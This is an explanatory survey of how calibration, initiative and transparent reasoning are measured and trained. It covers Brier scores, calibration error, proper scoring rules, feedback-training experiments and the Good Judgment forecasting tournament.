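# Can calibration, initiative and transparent reasoning be taught, and how is progress measured?

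## What the three traits are and how each is scored

Calibration is the match between how confident a person or language model is and how often they are right. Initiative is taking useful action without waiting to be asked. Transparent reasoning is giving a true account of one's reasons that others can check. Employers, teachers, intelligence agencies and AI developers have tried to train one or another of these traits. Meteorologists and psychologists have worked out exact formulas for scoring calibration. Initiative and transparent reasoning have no comparable formula, so researchers use counts, ratings and specially built tests.

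Someone who often says "I'm 80% sure", whether about a pharmacy being open or a train being late, is well calibrated if about four in five of those statements turn out to be right. A warehouse clerk shows initiative by noticing that a delivery address lacks a house number and phoning the customer before the van leaves. A clerk who phones every customer about every address also acts unasked, but not usefully. Transparent reasoning is a little harder to define, because an explanation can be accurate without being the real reason for a decision. Suppose a mechanic recommends new brake pads and explains that the old ones are down to two millimetres. The customer can check that with a ruler, but the explanation isn't transparent if the mechanic actually recommended the pads because the garage had missed its monthly sales target.

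Nobody can observe any of these traits directly. A single failed forecast of 80% is not a sign of bad calibration, because one in five such forecasts should fail. A researcher has to set many tasks and look at the pattern, and the choice of tasks affects the result. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, describe the hard–easy effect, in which people tend to be overconfident on questions that they get right 50 to 70% of the time and underconfident on questions that they get right 80 to 100% of the time. The same person can therefore seem overconfident on a hard quiz and underconfident on an easy one. A calibration score describes how someone did on a particular set of questions, and any statement about their calibration in general is an inference from it.

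### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

The simplest measure compares two averages. If a person answers a set of questions and attaches to each answer a probability that it is right, let $\bar{c}$ be the mean of those probabilities and $a$ the share of answers that are correct. Then

$$\text{confidence bias} = \bar{c} - a \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = |\bar{c} - a|$$

A positive bias is overconfidence and a negative bias is underconfidence; miscalibration is the size of the gap in either direction. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) used both measures and extended them to questions that call for a range ("between which two figures does the population of Toronto lie?"). If analysts give ranges at 90% confidence, 90% of the ranges should contain the true figure, and the bias is 0.90 minus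 the share that do. An analyst whose ranges contain the true figure 9 times in 20 has a bias of 0.45.

Averages can hide a good deal. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, showed their subjects the record of an invented respondent named Baruch, who answered 100 two-choice questions:

| Stated probability | Answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
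| 50% | 30 | 60% | 10 points |
| 60% | 10 | 80% | 20 points |
| 70% | 10 | 80% | 10 points |
| 75% | 20 | 65% | 10 points |
| 90% | 10 | 90% | none |
| 100% | 20 | 80% | 20 points |

Baruch's mean confidence is 72%, and 72 of the 100 answers are right. His confidence bias and miscalibration are both zero because his underconfidence at the bottom of the scale cancels his overconfidence at the top, where he is wrong on a fifth of the answers he calls certain.

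Expected calibration error avoids the cancelling by measuring the gap separately at each level of confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it as their main measure for programs that classify images and documents. One sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight proportional to the number of answers in it:

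$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Baruch's result is 0.12, so his confidence is off by 12 percentage points on average. If all his answers go into a single bin, the same formula gives zero, which is his miscalibration figure again. The result therefore depends on how many bins the researcher uses. It also depends on which questions were in the sample, which is why the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers the name "estimated calibration error".

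Lichtenstein and Fischhoff squared the gaps before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight. On that measure Baruch scores 0.018. They regarded 0.010 as the upper limit for calling a person "pretty well calibrated", and only 6 of their 71 real subjects scored below it.

### The Brier score and its parts

A person can do well on all the measures so far while knowing nothing. In an example that Stone and Opel repeat from the psychologists Liberman and Tversky, a doctor who puts the chance that each newborn will be a boy at 50% is perfectly calibrated but has told the parents nothing. Similarly, an analyst could hit the 90% target for ranges exactly by giving 18 that run from zero to ten billion people and two that are far too narrow.

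The Brier score covers both calibration and knowledge. For a question with a yes-or-no outcome it is the squared difference between the stated probability $f$ and the outcome $d$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. One then averages over all $N$ questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - d_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a person who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

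Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance of damage for each of 100 shipments, and 30 arrive damaged. Forecaster A knows only that about three shipments in ten suffer damage and says 30% every time. A's score is 0.7² = 0.49 on each of the 30 damaged shipments and 0.3² = 0.09 on each of the other 70, which averages to 0.210. Forecaster B looks at the packing and says 80% for 30 shipments, 21 of which arrive damaged, and 10% for the other 70, 9 of which arrive damaged. B's average score is 0.145.

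Calibration alone can be worthless to someone making a decision. A is perfectly calibrated, and B is slightly worse, since 70% of its 80% forecasts and 13% of its 10% forecasts came true. But A's forecasts don't help an owner who can afford to insure only 30 shipments decide which ones to choose. Choosing at random would cover 9 of the damaged shipments on average, while using B's forecasts would cover 21.

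The Brier score splits into parts that show where B's advantage comes from. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the version that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability $f_k$ into a group of size $n_k$, write $o_k$ for the share of that group that came true, and $o$ for the share of all questions that came true. Then

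$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{o(1-o)}_{\text{uncertainty}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

Uncertainty is a property of the questions. It equals the score of a judge who states the overall frequency every time, as A does. Discrimination, which some papers call resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to what turns out true than to what turns out false. Calibration error is the squared measure that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used.

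For B, discrimination is 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.30)² + 0.7 × (0.129 − 0.30)² = 0.0686. Calibration error is 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.70)² + 0.7 × (0.10 − 0.129)² = 0.0036. The table compares the two forecasters. For confidence bias, each forecast counts as a choice of the likelier answer, so a 10% forecast of damage becomes 90% confidence in no damage.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
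| Discrimination | 0 | 0.0686 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0036 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.145 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.05 |
| Confidence bias | 0 | +0.05 |

The forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistician can correct poor calibration after the fact, but no such correction improves discrimination. Anyone with B's record could relabel the 80% forecasts as 70% and the 10% forecasts as 13%, which would lower B's score to 0.141. No change to A's numbers would separate the damaged shipments from the sound ones. Statistical correction is therefore a cheap alternative to a training course that improves only calibration, at least where somebody keeps records.

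The split needs more care than the total. If one recomputes it on B's confidence in the likelier answer, the Brier score is still 0.145, but discrimination drops from 0.0686 to 0.0062, because it then measures how well B separates right answers from wrong ones instead of damaged shipments from sound ones. Stone and Opel asked for the probability of one fixed outcome for this reason. Merkle and Hartman raise a related difficulty with mixed lists of questions. Unlike the frequency of rain, the frequency with which "the first listed answer" is correct across questions about elections, epidemics and share prices means very little.

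### Two scales, and unequal questions

Published Brier scores come on two scales. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, originally added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so a forecast of rain counts once for "rain" and once for "no rain", and scores range from 0 to 2. In his example it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and a forecaster who said 30% each time scored 0.42, twice Forecaster A's 0.210. Many later authors count only one of the two outcomes, which gives a range from 0 to 1. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, kept the older form because the shorter one works only for questions with two possible outcomes. On the 0-to-1 scale, a person who says 50% to everything scores 0.25, which would be a respectable score on the 0-to-2 scale. Percentage improvements do not depend on the scale,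 so B beats A by 31% on both.

Comparing scores from different sets of questions is even more misleading. If only 5 shipments in 100 arrive damaged, a forecaster with no skill who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, far better than B. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Chang and colleagues let forecasters choose their own questions, so they compared each score with the average score on that question.

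### Why honesty pays under a proper scoring rule

Brier worried that weather forecasters might "play the system" by stating whatever number would look best afterwards, and his score removes the incentive to do so. A scoring rule is proper if judges expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other number gives a worse expected score.

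Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she says 70%, her penalty is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, so her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, it rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. It is 0.30 if she says 100%, and 0.25 if she is cautious and says 50%. In general, the expected penalty for stating $p$ while believing $q$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$.

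Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, our forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she would do best to exaggerate. Expected calibration error fails in the opposite direction, because B could bring it from 0.05 to zero by ignoring the packing and saying 30% about every shipment. Rewarding people for low calibration error alone therefore gives them some incentive to withhold what they know.

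The Brier score is one of many proper rules. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses it, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). A person who says 0% about something that then occurs gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, compared with 1 under the Brier score. Forecaster B has the better score under both rules (0.463 against 0.611 on the logarithmic score, with natural logarithms), but Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Choosing a rule therefore means judging which errors matter, and developers face the same choice when they use a scoring rule as a reward in training a language model.

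### Initiative and stated reasons

Initiative can't be measured with a Brier score, which requires a stated probability and a later outcome to check it against. Researchers can instead ask supervisors or the people themselves for ratings, count acts of initiative, or look at later results such as a firm's profits. A supervisor's rating may reflect how much the supervisor likes the person. Counting acts rewards people for doing more, even if the acts aren't useful, as when a clerk phones every customer. Profits matter in their own right, but they also depend on prices, weather and luck.

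The nearest thing to an objective test of initiative is to plant problems and see who deals with them. Imagine 20 orders, 10 with a faulty address and 10 without. One clerk phones about 8 of the faulty orders and 4 of the sound ones; another phones about 5 faulty orders and no sound ones. If a needless call is as bad as a missed fault, the second clerk does better, with 5 errors against 6. If a missed fault counts three times as much, the first clerk does better, with an error score of 10 against 15. The researcher has to judge how much worse a missed fault is than a needless call. The test is also limited to problems the researcher thought of in advance, whereas the most valuable initiative often concerns problems that nobody had thought of.

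Stated reasons are hard to score because readers can't see the actual reasons to compare them with. Readers can rate whether an argument is clear, whether its evidence holds up and whether the conclusion follows. That is enough for many purposes, such as finding out whether brake pads are worn. But such a rating would give full marks to a mechanic who makes a sound argument for replacing the pads when the real motive is a sales target.

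An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what actually produced the answer. To test this, a researcher has to change a factor and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a mechanic sees cars with equally worn brakes but recommends new pads more often when the garage is behind on its sales target. The target influenced the recommendations, so explanations that mention only pad thickness are unfaithful. A researcher can score faithfulness by counting how often explanations name a factor that was shown to change the decision. A person could score well by listing every conceivable influence, so a careful test also counts the named factors that made no difference. Even then, the score covers only the influences that the researcher thought to vary.

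### What to ask of a training study

Studies of training typically report a better score afterwards than before, but without an untrained comparison group, the improvement may have nothing to do with the training. Stone and Opel had students judge which period of art history a slide came from. The 25 students in the untrained group spent the training session on an unrelated task, but on the easier slides their share of correct answers still rose from 74.8% to 79.4% and their discrimination clearly improved. Practice or a somewhat easier second set of slides may explain these gains. In either case, a before-and-after comparison alone would have made them look like effects of training. Random assignment to training is best because volunteers may differ from other people to begin with.

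Transfer is improvement on tasks that differ from those in the training, and it comes in degrees. Kelly and Mandel studied a course that taught intelligence analysts with general-knowledge questions, and tested the analysts on city populations. The subject changed, but both the course and the test used quizzes with answers that can be looked up, unlike an analyst's daily work. We learn more about a person from a gain when the test differs more from the exercises.

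Testing whether a gain lasts requires a second test after some time has passed, and many studies did not include one. Chang and colleagues argue that one-session experiments cannot distinguish a lasting gain from a brief prompt to think harder.

It is hardest to establish whether training changed the trait or only a habit of response. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. According to ScienceBlog, about 96% of the participants would have scored better if they had expressed less confidence in every answer. In such a group, lowering every confidence rating raises scores without making anyone better at telling a shaky answer from a solid one. Decomposing the score helps to detect this, because relabelling every 90% as 80% leaves discrimination unchanged.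 It also helps to include questions on which people start out underconfident. Kelly and Mandel argue that a real gain in self-knowledge should raise confidence on those questions and lower it where people are overconfident, while a habit of caution lowers it everywhere.

People can also learn a blanket rule for initiative or for stating reasons. A clerk can learn to phone more often, and a mechanic can learn to give longer explanations. To detect this, a study has to include some orders with nothing wrong and some influences that made no difference.

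## Feedback training in the laboratory and in daily practice

The obvious way to train calibration is to show people their own record. They answer a few hundred questions, say how sure they are of each answer, and then see how often they were right when they said 70%, 80% or 100%. Psychologists have tested this in experiments since the 1950s. Confidence usually moves closer to accuracy, often after a single round of feedback, but much of the change seems to come from people stating lower numbers.

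### Eleven sessions, then three

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reported two experiments that trained 24 people in all. In the first, each subject attended 11 sessions. In each session, they answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions and stated the probability that each chosen answer was right. After every session, they received a graph of their calibration with their Brier score, calibration error and overconfidence, and discussed the results for five to ten minutes. The second experiment cut the training to three sessions.

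Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, report that for 12 of the trained subjects, average calibration error fell from 0.015 to 0.005 and confidence bias from +0.063 to +0.020. Over 200 questions, that change in bias means they went from overestimating their number of right answers by about 13 to overestimating it by about 4.

Almost all of this improvement came after the first feedback. The next ten sessions, with 2,000 more judgements, added very little, and the three-session experiment showed the same pattern. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because Koriat and colleagues had 200 other people answer three sets of ten questions without feedback and saw no trend in calibration across the sets. About a third of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before the training, so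 the averages include people who had almost nothing to correct.

The subjects also improved modestly on several related tasks that called for probabilities, but not on two others. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wrote that they did not understand why the training worked as well as it did or why it sometimes failed to carry over to other tasks.

### A new number or better self-knowledge

Koriat and colleagues thought the subjects learned so quickly because they had learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, recommends such adjustments to people who want to practise on their own. Someone who finds that she is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% sure can start reporting 65% whenever she feels that sure. A few hours and a few hundred factual statements are enough to find such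 patterns.

The adjustment is useful, but it isn't the same as knowing oneself better. Suppose that half of this person's 80% answers concern rivers, and she gets 80% of those right. The other half concern medieval kings, where she is guessing and gets 50% right. She can become perfectly calibrated in two ways:

| What she reports | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for everything, as before | 0.0225 | 0.250 |
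| 65% for everything | 0 | 0.228 |
| 80% for rivers, 50% for kings | 0 | 0.205 |

Only the last row requires her to notice that she knows rivers and doesn't know kings. Calibration error alone does not distinguish the last two rows. They differ in discrimination and in whether confidence varies with question difficulty.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured sensitivity to difficulty when they called back some of their trained subjects between three months and a year later. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, they compared 15 of these people with 12 untrained people and with 8 researchers and assistants, themselves included, who had read the literature on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 questions about which of two places has more people, which of two cities is farther from a third, or which of two events happened first. The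 experimenters called a question easy if the two figures behind it were far apart and hard if they were close together. They then divided the change in a person's mean confidence between hard and easy questions by the change in the share answered correctly:

$$\text{sensitivity to difficulty} = \frac{\bar{c}_{\text{easy}} - \bar{c}_{\text{hard}}}{a_{\text{easy}} - a_{\text{hard}}}$$

The ideal value is 1. A person who is equally confident on easy and hard questions scores 0.

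| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Confidence bias | +0.057 | −0.029 | −0.068 |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given at 100% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Months after the last session, the trained group still had the lowest calibration error, and its members called fewer answers certain than before. But they were no better than untrained people at telling easy questions from hard ones. Across all three groups, people got 81% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones right. With that gap, a sensitivity of 0.30 means that confidence rises by only about 7 points when accuracy rises by about 24. This is what one would expect if the training had taught people to lower their confidence ratings.

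Even the lower calibration error may be partly due to luck. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that their untrained subjects would be best calibrated on a test where they got about 78% right, and their trained subjects on one where they got about 63% right. The trained group scored 67%, the same as in its last round of training, so the test's difficulty happened to suit it. The comparison is also weakened because only trained subjects who agreed to return took the test, and because the experimenters asked them, but not the untrained group, to be as well calibrated as possible.

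All eight researchers were underconfident. They had received no feedback training, but they knew that people tend to be overconfident, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the eight had overcorrected. Reading about a bias can therefore be enough to lower the numbers people give, sometimes by too much. The researchers were also clearly more sensitive to difficulty than the other two groups, though nobody knows how they would have scored before they took up the subject.

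Some evidence suggests that overconfidence involves more than picking the wrong number. Koriat and colleagues pointed out that the training failed to help on some tasks that used the same form of response with different subject matter. If people had simply learned a better way of turning a feeling of confidence into a percentage, it should have helped there too. The argument is only suggestive, because the hard–easy effect means that a fixed correction also fails when the new questions are easier or harder than the old ones.

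Koriat and colleagues then improved calibration without giving any feedback. They had 68 people answer ten questions as usual and ten more after listing every reason they could think of for and against each answer. Confidence bias fell from +0.091 to +0.028 and calibration error from 0.022 to 0.005, about as much as the long training had achieved. In a follow-up, calibration error fell from 0.015 to 0.009 among people who wrote down one reason against their chosen answer, but hardly changed among those who wrote one in its favour. The researchers inferred that people are overconfident partly because they neglect evidence against the answer they have picked.

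However, people's confidence had no relation to the strength of the reasons they listed against their chosen answer, though it was higher when the first reason for that answer was strong (a correlation of 0.66). Koriat and colleagues suggested that having to look for contrary reasons lowered people's confidence in general, while they still used the supporting reasons to judge which answers deserved more confidence. This technique too may therefore have worked largely by lowering all the confidence ratings.

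Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, tried a procedure that put less emphasis on numbers and had people compare how much they knew about different questions. Apart from a few small improvements, people did no better than in earlier experiments. This is evidence that the percentage scale isn't the main problem. It also shows that prompting people to compare their knowledge across questions isn't enough to make them judge it well.

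### Three kinds of feedback

Feedback can take three forms. Performance feedback shows people how their confidence compared with their accuracy over many judgements, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's graphs did. Outcome feedback gives the correct answer to each question. Environmental feedback teaches the subject and the cues that predict the answer, as when a medical student learns that a high fever can point to pneumonia.

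Stone and Opel compared performance feedback with environmental feedback in their art-history experiment. They randomly assigned 84 students to one type of feedback or to no training. The students saw 100 slides, half easy and half hard, and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. After the training session, they judged 100 new slides.

The 29 students in the performance group each received a calibration graph and two to five minutes of individual advice, which stressed the danger of using extreme probabilities. The 30 students in the environmental group heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period and practised on 20 of the slides they had already seen. Both groups could use their notes in the second test. The table gives the scores before and after training. Higher scores are better for discrimination.

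| | Performance feedback | Environmental feedback | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bias, hard slides | 0.188 → 0.106 | 0.176 → 0.184 | 0.188 → 0.168 |
| Confidence bias, easy slides | 0.042 → −0.022 | 0.041 → 0.112 | 0.049 → 0.023 |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Discrimination, easy slides | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |
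| Brier score, hard slides | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |
| Brier score, easy slides | 0.187 → 0.176 | 0.177 → 0.152 | 0.175 → 0.153 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not change discrimination. On the hard slides, the reduction was larger than in the untrained group, though the difference was barely statistically significant. On the easy slides, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

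The students seem to have followed the advice literally. The other two groups used 0% and 100% more often than any other confidence rating, while the performance group rarely used either and gave most ratings between 30% and 70%. The performance group's confidence bias fell by 8 points on the hard slides and 6 points on the easy ones. Because they had been only 4 points overconfident on the easy slides, they ended up slightly underconfident there. A student who had become better at recognising shaky answers would have cut confidence mostly on the hard slides.

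The Brier scores are another reason to be modest about the results. On the hard slides, the performance group's score after training was still worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%, and most of its gain came from giving answers closer to the middle of the scale. The lecture raised the share of hard slides that students classified correctly from 57% to 71% and brought their Brier score below 0.25.

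The lecture also made students overconfident, most clearly on the easy slides, where their bias rose from 4 to 11 points. Stone and Opel suspected that the lecturer had presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students expected to get nearly everything right once they had learned them. They compare this with a 1965 study in which the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave clinical psychologists and students more and more information about a man named Joseph Kidd and asked them difficult questions about him. Their confidence rose, but their accuracy barely improved. Stone and Opel's students did learn from the lecture, but their confidence grew faster than their knowledge.

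Learning about a subject does not always have this effect. In an earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people studied samples of European and American handwriting. They then classified 71% of new samples correctly, against 51% for people without the practice, and their overconfidence fell. Nobody had told the participants any rules, and Stone and Opel think the participants had less reason to expect a high score. The hard–easy effect could also account for the fall, so it may not reflect greater self-knowledge.

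Outcome feedback has had mixed results in the studies Stone and Opel reviewed. Arkes, Christensen and colleagues (1987) gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who saw the correct answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others remained overconfident. But Stankov and Crawford (1997) found that people who saw the answers on a vocabulary test became more overconfident. Stone and Opel suggest that the answers unpleasantly surprised people in the first study and reassured them in the second. On this view, outcome feedback affects confidence by giving people an impression of how well they are doing, and it helps only if that impression is accurate.

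Feedback on whether an answer was right can also teach people about the task itself. Baranski and Petrusic had people make fine perceptual comparisons and say how confident they were. Telling them after every trial whether they had been right improved their discrimination on difficult tasks, which Stone and Opel's calibration graphs had not done.

### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Some people receive outcome feedback for years through work or play. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% finds out the next day whether it rained, and a bridge player who bids for ten tricks learns within minutes whether the partnership can take them. In 1981 the US Office of Naval Research sponsored a review of the calibration literature, and Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023) reprints its summary. The reviewers described weather forecasters as "quite well calibrated"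 and most other people as poorly calibrated. The psychologist Gideon Keren reported good calibration among expert bridge players in 1987.

There is a theoretical reason to expect prompt feedback to help. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argued that judges who learn each outcome before making the next judgement should always expect to be well calibrated. Judges without this feedback should expect good calibration only if they regard the events as independent.

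Suppose a dispatcher thinks there is a 60% chance of a dock strike that would delay all ten of this week's shipments, and that otherwise every shipment will be on time. She therefore forecasts a 60% chance of delay for each one. But she knows that either all ten will be late or none will, so the share of late shipments can't match her forecast. If she learns what happened to the first shipment before she judges the second, she can forecast 100% or 0% for the rest. A person can therefore reason soundly and still be miscalibrated on a set of linked questions whose answers all arrive at the end. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

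The forecasters' record suggests, but doesn't prove, that long practice with prompt feedback improves calibration. People who judge odds badly may leave forecasting or stop playing serious bridge, so those who remain could have been well calibrated from the start. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that a third of their subjects needed little training, which makes this quite plausible. Experienced forecasters and players also know their subject better than beginners, so a beginner given the same feedback might not become as well calibrated.

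Forecasters also judge much the same kind of event every day, with measurements and long records to consult, while quiz questions cover unrelated subjects. The 1981 reviewers looked at ranges that should contain the true figure 98% of the time. When most people give such ranges, 20 to 50% of the true figures fall outside them instead of 2%. Some weather data suggested that forecasters avoid this error, but the reviewers could not say whether this was due to training, experience, special instructions or the quantities they forecast, such as tomorrow's high temperature.

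To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to take people who have not chosen the work, give a random half of them prompt feedback for a long time, and then test everyone on the same questions. Stone and Opel assigned people at random but trained them for less than an hour. Forecasters at the weather services have had years of practice but were not randomly assigned to it. The four-year forecasting tournament that Chang and colleagues studied came closer to combining random assignment with long practice.

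### When feedback does not help

Martin and Mandel (2025) tested performance feedback based on a formula called the Practical scoring rule in two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, and found that it did not improve calibration (*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*). The result deserves considerable weight because, with so many participants, the experiments had a far better chance of detecting a modest effect than most earlier ones.

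Martin and Mandel wanted a method that could reach many people in any field. They noted that known methods of reducing bias usually rely on intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects made 200 judgements before seeing any results, which they then discussed with someone who understood the graph. Stone and Opel's students each had a short talk with an experimenter, who asked them to repeat the main advice and went over it again with anyone who got it wrong. A person who sees only a score may not work out that they should say 100% less often.

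That would explain the difference, but the experiments also differ in their scoring rules and participants, so the facilitator may not be the cause. A better test would give everyone the same questions and scores, and have a facilitator explain the scores to a random half. If only that half improved, researchers would still need to check whether its members had learned anything beyond the advice to lower their numbers.

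Feedback can also fail because people can't fix the problem it identifies by adjusting their confidence. In an experiment that Stone and Opel describe, Benson and Önkal (1992) asked people to forecast football games. Those who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, mostly by becoming less overconfident. Another group received feedback on its discrimination, the ability to tell winners from losers, and did not improve on any measure. Learning that they discriminate poorly doesn't tell forecasters which team will win.

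## One hour of training in a four-year forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project gave people less than an hour of training, which taught them a method for arriving at a probability and warned them against overconfidence. It then scored their forecasts of world events for most of a year. Trained forecasters scored better than untrained ones in all four years of the project, from 2011 to 2015. The project both assigned people to training at random and followed them for a long time, while the laboratory studies each did only one of these.

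### How the tournament worked

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, paid for the tournament. Five university teams competed to give it the most accurate daily probabilities on political and economic questions. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams.

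The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that entrants in the first two years needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The volunteers were 36 years old on average, 83% were men, and 64% had some postgraduate training. Those who made enough forecasts received $150 after the first year and $250 after the second, regardless of their accuracy. Leaderboards showed them how their Brier scores compared with other people's.

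The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, and to working alone or in an online team. In the first year, some forecasters worked alone but could see others' forecasts. The yearly results below come from Chang and colleagues, who compared trained and untrained people working on their own.

The tournament had 100 to 150 questions each year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. IARPA tried to leave out events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, and each forecast stood until they changed it. The project calculated a Brier score, which ranges from 0 to 2, for each day a question was open, then averaged the daily scores. Chang and colleagues also give standardised scores, which compare each score with the average on the same question, so that forecasters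 don't gain by picking easy questions.

### What the lesson taught

In the first year, the training came in two versions, each about 45 minutes long. Scenario training, which resembled the training intelligence analysts already received, taught people to challenge their assumptions, identify what was driving events, and imagine the best and worst cases. Probability training taught people to look up how often similar things had happened before, average several estimates, use statistical models where they existed, and watch for common biases. It also included a brief form of the feedback training that psychologists had tried in the laboratory, a short quiz in which people stated their confidence and then learned how accurate they had been.

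The project merged the two versions in the second year. In the third it added advice on politics and summed up the whole lesson in the acronym CHAMPS KNOW:

| Letter | Advice |
|---|---|
| C | Use comparison classes |
| H | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Adjust forecasts when there is reason to |
| M | Use mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Carry out a post-mortem on past forecasts |
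| S | Select the right questions to answer |
| K | Know the powerful people and what they want |
| N | Consider the norms and procedures of institutions |
| O | Take in other perspectives |
| W | Allow for wildcards and accidents |

In the fourth year, S became advice on how much effort to give each question.

Suppose a question asks whether a country's finance minister will leave office in the next 100 days. The forecaster starts with a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. She finds 60 earlier 100-day periods in comparable governments. The finance minister left in 9 of them, so her first estimate is 15%.

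On day 41, newspapers report a quarrel between the minister and the president, and the forecaster goes back to her 60 cases. Such reports had appeared in 6 of the 9 periods in which the minister left and in 17 of the 51 in which the minister stayed. Since 6 of the 23 periods with a reported quarrel ended in a departure, she moves to 26%. Had she reacted to the news alone, she might have jumped to 70%. By day 81 the quarrel has died down and only 20 days remain, so she lowers her forecast to 5%.

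If the minister stays, a forecast of $p$ scores $2p^2$ for each day it stands, and lower scores are better. Her daily score is 0.045 for the first 40 days, 0.135 for the next 40 and 0.005 for the last 20, which averages to 0.07. A forecaster who also started at 15% but jumped to 70% on day 41 and stayed there would score 0.61. If the minister left on the last day, though, the hasty forecaster would score 0.69 and she would score 1.38, so a better method can easily lose on a single question.

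Chang and colleagues apply the same idea to US intelligence agencies' confidence before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. At the time, 26 of the world's 194 countries (13%) had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as did 3 of 18 in the Middle East (17%). These figures weren't conclusive, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and wasn't a typical country. But Chang and colleagues argue that the large gap between 17% and near certainty should have made the analysts hesitate, and they found no record that the analysts had considered such a rate.

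### Four years of scores

The table shows the average Brier scores of people working alone. Lower is better.

| | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, probability training | 0.42 (152 people) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| Year 1, scenario training | 0.42 (same 152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
| Year 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| Year 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| Year 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

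These numbers come from Chang and colleagues' table of results, which differs from the rest of their paper in two places. The abstract gives the improvement as 6 to 11%, but the table shows 12% for year 2. The text on year 4 swaps the group labels, which would make the untrained group more accurate.

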